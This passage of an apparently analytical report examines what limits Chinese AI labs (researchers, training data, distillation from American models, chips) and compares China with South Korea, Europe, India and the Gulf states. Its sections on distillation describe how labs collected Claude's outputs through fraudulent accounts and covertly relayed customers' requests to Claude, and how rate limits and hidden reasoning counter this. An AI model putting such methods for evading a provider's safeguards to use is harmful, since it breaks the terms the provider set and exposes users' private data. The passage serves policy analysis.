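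The response test gives a similar result. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose from 27 to 41 percent in three years, and DeepSeek's author pool grew by 60 percent in about one year. Over roughly the same period, the lag behind American models did not clearly shrink. The added researchers may have kept the lag from growing while American companies bought far more chips, but if talent were the binding input, they should have produced a clearer improvement. There has not yet been a clean test of the opposite case, in which a leading Chinese lab loses several key people but keeps its chips.

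Labs work around a shortage of experienced people without taking the kind of legal risks that companies take to get chips. They put up booths at conferences and offer returnees good jobs, and the state pays for recruitment schemes. MiniMax advertised 16 jobs in San Francisco in June, although it earns most of its revenue abroad and some of those jobs may be in sales.

The survivors test is the hardest to interpret. Labs with mostly home-trained staff, such as DeepSeek, have done as well as any others in China, which would be surprising if foreign experience were essential. But Moonshot, whose founder Yang Zhilin trained in America, made the strongest Chinese model of the summer. China might therefore gain a lot from a few more people like Yang, even though it would gain little from another thousand good graduates without chips to use.

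## Data: text, annotation, state records and the outputs of rival models

Whether data holds China back depends on the kind of data. Chinese labs have about as much web text as their American rivals, but they find it harder to get expert-written examples and good exercises for the later stages of training. Many have used the outputs of American models instead, which OpenAI and Anthropic made harder to collect during 2026.

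### Web text and the rules on using it

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta, which had far more chips, trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion. Much of the text is the same for everyone, because anyone can download large archives of the public web.

Good Chinese text is somewhat scarcer. A lot of Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where Tencent controls access, so rival labs can't freely copy it. This probably matters little for frontier models, since most published code and scientific writing is in English.

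China also regulates training data. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that serve the Chinese public to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information. Under a technical standard, they should reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful by the state's definition. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes the internet regulator's yearly "clean internet" campaigns, which also shape what is online.

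These rules make filtering more expensive but remove little that a model needs for mathematics or programming. They also create demand for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude for such answers, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. American developers face copyright suits, and some pay over $100 million a year for licences, so it isn't clear that Chinese law is the heavier burden.

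### Expert examples and practice environments

In annotation, people label, rank or write examples for a model to learn from. When annotation was mainly for image recognition, most of the work was simple, such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs, and China had plenty of cheap labour for it. In 2024 the government named seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and the coal city of Datong, as national annotation bases, which are meant to create jobs as well as data.

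Frontier labs now need mathematicians, doctors and programmers who can write hard problems and correct solutions. An annotation base whose workers label street scenes doesn't supply that expertise. Money seems to limit expert annotation, since Liang Wenfeng has complained about the cost of good labelling, and the richer ByteDance and Alibaba have their own labelling teams.

A practice environment is software in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. For a programming task, it might contain a program with a bug, tools to edit and run it, and hidden tests that check whether the repair worked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

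Building environments takes a lot of ordinary engineering. To teach a model to use a computer, for example, engineers may have to copy existing websites for it to practise on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says that American labs found this slow and outsourced much of it. According to Interconnects, a single environment can cost a company like Anthropic or OpenAI more than $10 million, and total spending is hundreds of millions a year.

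Lambert asked the Chinese labs he visited whether they bought environments from the same American companies or from Chinese equivalents. They said China has a data industry but its products are relatively poor, so building environments in-house is often better. Researchers spend a meaningful part of their time building them.

The lack of good suppliers may be a smaller handicap than it sounds. At $150,000 a year, the middle of DeepSeek's range for junior researchers, $10 million pays for about 67 years of a researcher's work. If chips limit the number of experiments a lab can run, its researchers have time for other things. AI now does some of the work too. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement-learning environments, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

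### What Chinese data policy has delivered

The Chinese state holds medical, court, transport and other records on a scale that no company could match. In 2020 it named data the "fifth factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The reforms since then have mostly tried to turn records that public bodies already hold into something companies can use:

- 2022: The "Data Twenty Measures" separated the right to hold data from the right to process it and the right to sell products made from it. A company can then earn money from a hospital's records without owning them.
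- 2023: The government created the National Data Administration to coordinate data policy.
- September 2024: A central government opinion let authorised companies manage and sell public data under state supervision.
- Early 2025: Public institutions had to work out fair fees for commercial use, while use for the public benefit stayed free. In March a national platform for registering public data sets began trial operation.

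Local governments still choose which data to share first and set fees below a central maximum. Wuhan and Guangzhou, for example, have published detailed guidance.

China also has dozens of data exchanges, where companies can list data sets for sale. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015, and Shanghai's followed in 2021. The exchanges have had trouble attracting trade, partly because buyers can't judge a data set without seeing it, but showing it to them gives it away. Many companies prefer private deals with partners they know.

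The policy has produced a legal framework, a registry and price lists, but there is little public evidence that it has contributed much to any leading language model.

Medicine is the best candidate for a real advantage. Graylin reports that one firm at the Shanghai conference described free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. He calls China's lead in health data structural and growing, and notes that export controls can't affect it. He also describes a model from a 15-year study of 150,000 people that predicted serious heart problems over ten years with an AUC of about 0.78, meaning that it gave a person who went on to have such a problem a higher risk than a person who did not about 78 percent of the time. Hospitals could use this, but it would not help a general model write software.

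### The facial-recognition precedent

The strongest evidence that state data can build an AI industry comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies Chinese firms that won contracts from local police departments. A firm that runs a department's face-matching system can train on the department's video. Some departments had far more cameras than others, so the paper compares contracts that came with a lot of data to contracts that came with little.

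They used official software registrations to count each firm's new products, separating those for government customers from commercial ones. After winning a data-rich contract, firms released substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor contracts did. Both groups had won police business, so the money and prestige of a government customer can't easily explain the difference. The economists attribute it to the reuse of data and trained algorithms, since a system trained to match faces for the police can also be used to control office doors.

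The result probably does not carry over to general language models. It depended on the state holding much more of the right data than private firms did, and on the commercial product needing the same kind of data as the police. A general model learns mostly from public text, code and exercises with checkable answers, and the Chinese state has no special store of those. Police and tax records are also sensitive, and a public chatbot trained on them could leak them.

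The benefit of state data could carry over to narrower products, such as a diagnostic model trained on hospital records or a traffic system trained on a city's sensors. Such data may thus help China spread AI through its economy without helping its labs lead or follow at the frontier.

### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation copies a stronger model's probabilities. At each point in a text, the "teacher" gives every possible next token w a probability p(w), and the "student" gives it q(w). Training adjusts the student to reduce

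−Σ p(w) log q(w),

which is smallest when q equals p everywhere.

A lab that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the text, which shows the token the teacher picked at each point but not the teacher's probabilities. So the lab trains the student to reduce −log q(w) for that token alone. Because the teacher picks w with probability p(w), this averages out to the same sum over many texts. The training target is the same, but the signal is noisier, so the student needs more text. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this version, but it remains in common use.

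In 2024, in a typical small project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, describes the project and finds that the practice has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

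Training on a stronger model's outputs saves compute because the developer doesn't have to search for good answers itself. If its own model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average to produce one correct solution to learn from. A rival's model that succeeds half the time needs two, and those run on the rival's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this attracts developers short of computing power, because one expensive query yields an answer they can reuse many times.

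A strong model can also write new exercises for a student model or grade its attempts, which avoids paying for annotation. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

American complaints began with OpenAI, which opened an investigation with Microsoft after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed. Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. In September Anthropic accused others, including Alibaba, and reported that Moonshot had greatly increased its activity.

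Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. Applying that rate to the other campaigns gives a rough idea of their size in tokens.

| Campaign, as reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot, reported in February | over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
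| MiniMax, reported in February | over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 180 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 1.2 trillion |

The last figure is about 8 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Some of the tokens would be the labs' own prompts, and some answers would be useless for training, so the amount of usable material was smaller.

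The clearest Chinese reply came from officials rather than the labs. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. Distillation is not illegal, and American labs distil their own models all the time. Anthropic accepts this but objects to covert, industrial-scale collection that breaks its terms of service and often uses accounts opened with stolen cards or identities.

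### How much distillation saves, and what it can't transfer

Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek itself, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the results on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
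| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but only about half of R1's advantage over random guessing on GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25 percent. MATH alone would therefore greatly overstate the small model's ability. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score more than a hundredfold.

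Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills, based on patchy evidence from two other sources. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but its developers also used improvements other than distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and in one comparison users preferred the full GPT-5 to the mini version only 56 percent of the time.

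At a lag of four to eight months, the earlier calculation put the effective gap between Chinese and American labs at two- to fourfold instead of tenfold. A 2.5- to fivefold saving from distillation would account for the whole difference. But skill and the bigger chip stocks of ByteDance and Alibaba surely account for some of it, so the net saving is probably towards the lower end of that range or below it.

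A lab also doesn't need much data to distil a narrow version of a model. According to Epoch AI, around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, a twenty-fifth of what MiniMax may have collected.

But distillation can't easily take a student model past its teacher, and it only works on models the lab can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Small student models lose factual knowledge, as OpenAI's mini models do. Learning to act over many steps in varied settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. So a lab that distils still has to build practice environments and find the chips to run them.

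Distillation also works better when the student model is trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model of 3 billion parameters on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone and 52 to 55 percent after training on the teachers' reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the reasoning raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16. Summaries of the reasoning helped, but less than the full text did. The student was very small, but the results suggest why American labs hide their models' raw reasoning and why Chinese labs try to get it anyway.

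### Is its role exaggerated?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that the scale of distillation Anthropic had documented did not look like mass theft to him. He doesn't know how often Chinese companies try to extract hidden reasoning and how often they pay for ordinary answers, and he has little sympathy for Anthropic in the second case. He also worries that a crackdown would mostly hurt academics and small companies, which rely on distillation. Jernite and colleagues go further and argue that American companies attribute the performance of Chinese models to distillation even though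 the companies' own figures show minimal access. They give DeepSeek as an example.

By the estimate above, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges gave it about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what is enough to distil R1 once. MiniMax had 87 times as many exchanges, yet the researchers Lambert met named DeepSeek as the lab with the best research judgement.

Later evidence weakens the sceptics' case, though. Lambert spoke in the spring, before Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in three months. Anthropic also says DeepSeek later collected Claude's reasoning by passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. The figure of 150,000 covers only what one American company detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have collected more from OpenAI, which has accused it separately.

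Both sides have interests in this dispute. Anthropic competes with these labs and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, which uses distillation to make its Olmo models. Distillation probably gave Chinese labs a large boost, but no public evidence shows that it helped them more than their own engineering did.

### What happened when access tightened

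The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure on Chinese developers in November from both new American computing rules and American labs' efforts to stop distillation. Effects have been reported at two labs.

Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An anonymous source attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, and new limits on renting chips abroad could delay its release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an update of a model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

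Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot has also slowed down and has started to distil Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said that recent releases from Google and Meta made their models attractive substitutes. A safeguard at one or two labs is therefore less effective if another lab sells a model nearly as good.

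These are reports of delays from anonymous sources, not measurements of capability. Zhipu and Moonshot also have reason to blame American restrictions for missing their schedules. But the timing suggests that the safeguards had some effect of their own, because the computing rule took effect only on 19 November, too late to be the main reason Zhipu missed a November release.

Limits on the number of exchanges would have to work almost perfectly to stop narrow distillation. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which at 7,700 tokens each would yield 4 billion tokens in about four hours. Hiding the reasoning is more promising, since it makes each exchange less useful for distillation. Broad skills such as long programming tasks probably take far more than 4 billion tokens, so limits on volume could matter more for those.

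### The four tests applied to data

Rival models' outputs have been cheap. At $10 per million tokens, Alibaba's 1.2 trillion would cost $12 million, about half a percent of the cost of the training cluster Liang wanted and close to the price of one expensive American practice environment. Expert annotation and environments cost much more in total, but a few hundred million dollars a year is still small beside DeepSeek's June funding round, so a well-funded lab can afford them. Start-ups that haven't raised a similar round may have to do without them.

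The response test gives mixed results. Nobody has tied a jump in a Chinese model's ability to a new supply of text or public records, despite six years of data policy, but reduced access to American models seems to have slowed two leading labs within months. Of the five kinds of data, then, only the outputs of stronger models show signs of being scarce.

Anthropic's September report strengthens the evidence from workarounds that labs are short of data. Ordinary distillation is a weak sign of a shortage, but Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot is unlikely to have done this to save chips for serving, because 30,000 requests a day is very little traffic for a company of its size. It seems to have wanted the data badly enough to risk its customers' private data and its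 own reputation.

Distilled data is largely the product of a rival's chips. A lab without enough compute to have its own model search for correct solutions has to get them elsewhere. In the economic model of a lab with a budget and a chip ration, each additional chip becomes more valuable when the price of distilled data rises. Heavy use of distillation is therefore better evidence of a shortage of chips than of a shortage of data, and tighter safeguards against it probably make the chip shortage worse.

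The survivors test also suggests that data from a lab's own users is not the limiting input. If it were, ByteDance should be well ahead, given Doubao's huge audience. Its Chinese rivals do fear it, but Moonshot, with far fewer users, made the strongest Chinese model of the summer, using chips rented abroad and millions of answers from Claude.

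## The same test in the Gulf, South Korea, Europe and India

Outside the United States, no country with public money and open access to Nvidia's chips has a better model than China, which suggests that chips are not all that holds Chinese labs back. South Korea, France and India face no chip restrictions comparable to China's, and American licences have let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy in bulk since late 2025. Yet the strongest model from outside the United States and China, South Korea's Motif 3, ranked only tenth in the world in August 2026.

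The Korean and Gulf figures in the table are from 2026. Most of the European and Indian ones are from 2024 and 2025, so conclusions about those two are less certain.

| | Public money | Advanced chips | Leading developers and best model | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | state-backed campus costing about $30 billion | buildings for the first 200 MW finished, 5 GW planned | Technology Innovation Institute, MBZUAI; a 2025 model built on Alibaba's Qwen | gaining AI staff fast |
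| Saudi Arabia | Humain, owned by the state investment fund, is seeking $2.5 billion | over 6 GW planned | Humain; Arabic models | gaining AI staff fast |
| South Korea | 2.08 trillion won ($1.5 billion) budgeted for chips in 2026, half of it paid out by August; 4.7 trillion from 2027 | 13,100 state chips in service, 50,000 promised, plus 210,000 in company plans | Motif, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG; tenth in the world | fourth-largest workplace for top researchers |
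| France and EU | €20 billion announced for "gigafactories" | about 24,000 in the JUPITER supercomputer; about 100,000 planned per gigafactory | Mistral; a design like DeepSeek-V3's, a year later | founders from Google DeepMind and Meta |
| India | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, under 2 billion budgeted for the first after cuts | over 38,000 listed for subsidised rent | Sarvam AI; a 105-billion-parameter model | third-largest loser of AI staff |

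### South Korea

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to build a national model. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, a SemiAnalysis article, that fifteen groups applied and the government picked five. It evaluates them about every six months, drops the weakest and gives the others more support. In the first round it rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for three of the teams and spent about $45 million on data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only the start-up Upstage accepted. The contest's total budget is about $350 million, a twentieth of DeepSeek's June funding round.

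The highest-scoring model in South Korea's national AI contest came from Motif, a team that the judges then eliminated. Motif split off in February 2025 from Moreh, which makes AI infrastructure software, and joined the contest a year later as a replacement. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, while Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The science ministry said Motif lost on usability, which counted for more than benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation of test questions.

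By the survivors test, Motif's result suggests that a large staff and a rich parent company are not what a Korean lab needs most. The vice minister for science described Motif's research team as small, according to an interview transcript in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). Experience with training systems, which was Moreh's business, may have helped more. But this is one team's result on one index, and the conglomerates may have aimed their models at customers instead of benchmarks.

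South Korea's best-known chip figure is the 260,000 that Nvidia promised in October 2025. 한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*, used data that the ministry gave to parliament to show how little of this had arrived a year later:

- 210,000 of the chips are plans that Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver announced without any agreement with the state. SK Telecom expects to start offering services in 2029.
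- The other 50,000 are the state's. It had contracts or orders for about 32,000.
- 13,100 were in service.
- The state ordered 9,704 more in June 2026, and by 8 October suppliers had delivered 2,608.

Another 15,000 of the state's chips are for a National AI Computing Center, which broke ground only in August, according to *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (한, 2026).

South Korea's problem is clearer from how it has allocated the chips already in service than from the chips it is missing. The state has allocated 7,848 Nvidia B200s and 2,256 H200s to 215 projects, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s and an H200 as one, these 10,104 chips equal about 22,000 H100s, slightly more than Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had in May. DeepSeek uses its chips for one line of models, while the average Korean project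 has 47 chips.

Users were also slow to put the chips to work, with average use rising from 26.8 percent in March to 51.5 percent in September. Telecompaper's headline is overstated, because the ministry says even skilled users reach only 50 to 60 percent. Small firms do worse. In *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*, 남 and 한 (2026) found that 73 percent of the chips allocated in 2026 under a separate programme that rents chips to small firms ran below half capacity. The ministry has not established why.

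The state's June order works out at about $159,000 per chip, more than three times the $44,000 that DeepSeek would pay for a GB300 on the earlier estimate. The contracts probably include servers, data-centre space and years of operation, so the gap is not clear evidence of a scarcity premium.

In a 2023 survey that 남 and 한 cite, Korean AI companies rated the shortage of staff at 4.25 out of 5 and the shortage of computing infrastructure at 3.62. Yet one in three people with AI master's degrees and doctorates from state-funded programmes had not found a job, according to 이데일리's *정부가 키운 AI 석·박사 3명 중 1명 미취업…해외 이동도 늘어* (2026). 이귀전's *더 큰 연구 무대·보상 찾아 해외로* (2026) reports that 16 percent of AI specialists who have worked in Korea now work abroad. The likeliest explanation is that companies want experienced people and either can't find them or won't pay what foreign employers do. Much as in China,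 new graduates are not scarce.

Korean officials have concluded that the effort was too small and too divided. The contest originally aimed for 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government now accepts this goal has become harder to reach. A separate frontier project starts in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity, ten times the contest's budget. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Companies must match the state's money, which would bring the total close to DeepSeek's June funding round. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so even success would leave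 South Korea roughly where China is now.

South Korea seems to be limited mainly by the scale of any single effort, and second by a shortage of experienced engineers. Access to chips was fairly clearly not the main problem in 2026, because the state already had about as much compute as DeepSeek. The ranking of scale above engineers is much less certain.

### France and the European Union

In December 2025 Mistral, the leading French lab, released Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which is almost the same size, on 2,048 H800s. Mistral could legally buy better chips than DeepSeek, and more of them, but it arrived at a similar design a year later.

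Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so a lack of people who have trained large models is a weaker explanation here than in the Gulf. A lack of money is a stronger one. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, giving up about 15 percent of the company for roughly $2 billion. Outside investors in DeepSeek paid over $4 billion for about 9 percent. By the price test, capital was more than three times as expensive for Mistral as for DeepSeek, although investors may have thought DeepSeek the better company.

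European developers also look abroad for money. At its AI summit in February 2025, France announced €109 billion of investment, nearly all of it private, of which the UAE was to provide €30 to 50 billion. Three months later, Mistral, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, due to open in 2028. One would expect labs short of capital to seek partners like these.

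The public compute that already exists is mainly used for science. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that the EU co-financed, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each comparable to an H100, so it has more computing power than DeepSeek had in May. But researchers share it and have to apply for time on it, and they use it for climate models, medicine and physics as well as AI. The Commission's planned gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each, would suit a frontier lab much better. The response test can't be applied until they operate.

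Europe therefore appears to be limited by capital, and the shortage of capital appears to come from weak demand for European models. European companies can buy American models, so a European lab has no protected market like the one Chinese labs grew up in. This conclusion is tentative, since Mistral might have chosen a modest model because its business customers want cheap ones.

### India

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 104 billion rupees over five years. It allocated 5.5 billion for the first year, then cut that to 1.7 billion ($21 million). The programme couldn't spend its first-year budget, so it was short of something other than money, most likely the time and staff to set it up.

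India's AI mission pays part of the rent on chips in private data centres and owns few itself. By late 2025 it had listed more than 38,000 chips for hire at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The price test doesn't work here because the rent is subsidised.

The response test is more informative. In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, to build a national model, and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months. At full use that is about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, about a seventh of the size of Zhipu's GLM-5.4. Sarvam had to train several models and run its experiments within those hours, and it aimed for Indian languages and low cost. But a shortage of chips can't fully explain why it trailed.

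India's clearest weakness is that its researchers leave. In MacroPolo's 2022 count, only about a fifth of top AI researchers with a first degree from India still worked there, compared with 57 percent for China. LinkedIn data reported on a Korean news site rank India second in the world for growth in AI specialists but third for losing them (유진 2026, *인도는 AI 인재 키워서 뺏기고, 중동은 돈으로 샀다*). The survivors test fits this, because Indian start-ups do best with small models for local languages, which need fewer experienced people and chips. India's binding input is probably researchers with large-scale experience, but its public spending is so low that capital could easily be the next limit, and confidence in that order is low.

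### The Gulf states

The UAE has the largest project. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the state-linked company G42 would build with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the country would replace the campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target. Work continued, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by 8 December, though this does not prove that the chips inside are running.

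If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 Blackwell chips, the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. That is over 12 times what DeepSeek had in May. But little of that computing power is likely to train Emirati models. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the campus's first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, which is a sensible plan for a country with cheap energy.

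Gulf investors also send money abroad, as El Salvador's banks did. OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi this autumn, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 to 30 billion OpenAI funding round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). By the price test, capital is abundant in the UAE and promising local labs are scarce.

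Saudi Arabia is following the same path but is at an earlier stage. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for data centres, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The newspaper notes that Gulf projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI.

The UAE works around its shortage of researchers by hiring from abroad, and according to LinkedIn figures its AI workforce is growing unusually fast. It also builds on models developed elsewhere. In September 2025 MBZUAI, a state-funded AI university in Abu Dhabi, presented K2 Think, a reasoning model made by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The university relied on Alibaba's work even though the UAE, unlike Alibaba, was free to buy Nvidia chips.

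### The UAE against DeepSeek

The UAE once trained a model at a scale similar to DeepSeek's, which allows a closer comparison. In September 2023 the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. DeepSeek released its V3 model 15 months later.

| | Falcon 180B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2023 | December 2024 |
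| Active parameters | 180 billion | 37 billion |
| Training text | 3.5 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Chip-hours | about 7 million (A100) | 2.8 million (H800) |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta's best open model at the time | Llama 2, 8.4 × 10²³ | Llama 3.1, 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The operation counts assume six operations per active parameter per token, and the two totals are nearly the same. V3 was far more capable, but much of that is due to its later date. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, they would cut it by a factor of about four over 15 months.

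Comparing each model with Meta's best open model of its own time removes most of that advantage. Falcon 180B used about 4.5 times as much training compute as Llama 2 and scored 68.7 against 67.4 on a popular leaderboard. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1 and did about as well. The Emirati team therefore got much less from its compute than usual, and the Chinese team got much more.

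After that, the Emirati institute's new models through mid-2025 were smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters, while DeepSeek went on to release R1 and V4 Pro. Money doesn't explain this difference. In November 2025 the United States also licensed G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s, which is more than four times DeepSeek's stock in May 2026.

The earlier model of a lab with chips and researchers gives the opposite result for the UAE than for China. At an elasticity of 0.5, the UAE would gain far more from doubling its experienced researchers than from doubling its chips.

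The comparison shows that ample money and chips do not by themselves produce a strong lab. It is much weaker evidence about which missing input matters most, because too many other things differ:

- American rules required licences for advanced chips in the Gulf from late 2023, so the UAE was itself partly rationed while DeepSeek was improving. Chips licensed in late 2025 have had little time to produce a model.
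- DeepSeek is the best of more than a hundred Chinese attempts. An average Chinese lab from the Hundred Model War might look no better than the Emirati institute.
- The UAE may not want a frontier model of its own badly enough to pay for one, since it can buy OpenAI's services and own part of the company.
- DeepSeek recruits from a large pool of Chinese graduates and learns from rival labs in the same cities. The UAE has about 11 million people and very few labs.

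The last difference is probably the best explanation. The UAE seems to be limited most by having too few experienced researchers and too little local industry to train more. Confidence is moderate because the question of ambition remains open.

Chips are the limiting input in China because it already has the researchers, the companies and enough capital to use more chips. Each of the other five countries is missing at least one of these. South Korea will soon provide a better test than the Gulf. Nvidia says a Vera Rubin chip does 3.5 times the training work of a Blackwell, so the 10,000 Rubin chips in the frontier project equal about 35,000 GB300s, the number the United States licensed for G42. Unlike G42's, they are meant for Korean developers training a Korean model. If that model still trails the best Chinese ones a year after the chips arrive, South Korea's limit will appear to be its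 shortage of experienced people. If it catches up, the earlier problem was probably that nobody had put enough money and chips into a single lab.

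## International measures and the input each one limits

If chips are what Chinese labs lack most, foreign measures that reduce their chip supply should hurt them more than measures aimed at their money or staff. Foreign governments and companies use both kinds. Some take effect within weeks and others over a decade, and all of them do some harm to the country that imposes them.

### Licences for chip sales

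Sales licences limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, used to presume it would refuse sales of chips as strong as Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The change also covers AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The conditions published in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what customers in the United States receive, and require the buyer to screen remote users. The Chinese quota for the H200 will therefore stop growing if American customers stop buying the chip.

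Tencent's capital expenditure is the best evidence that licences work, because it fell in 2025 when the company had cash but could not get enough chips. The H200 approvals are evidence of the limits of licences, because Beijing kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland.

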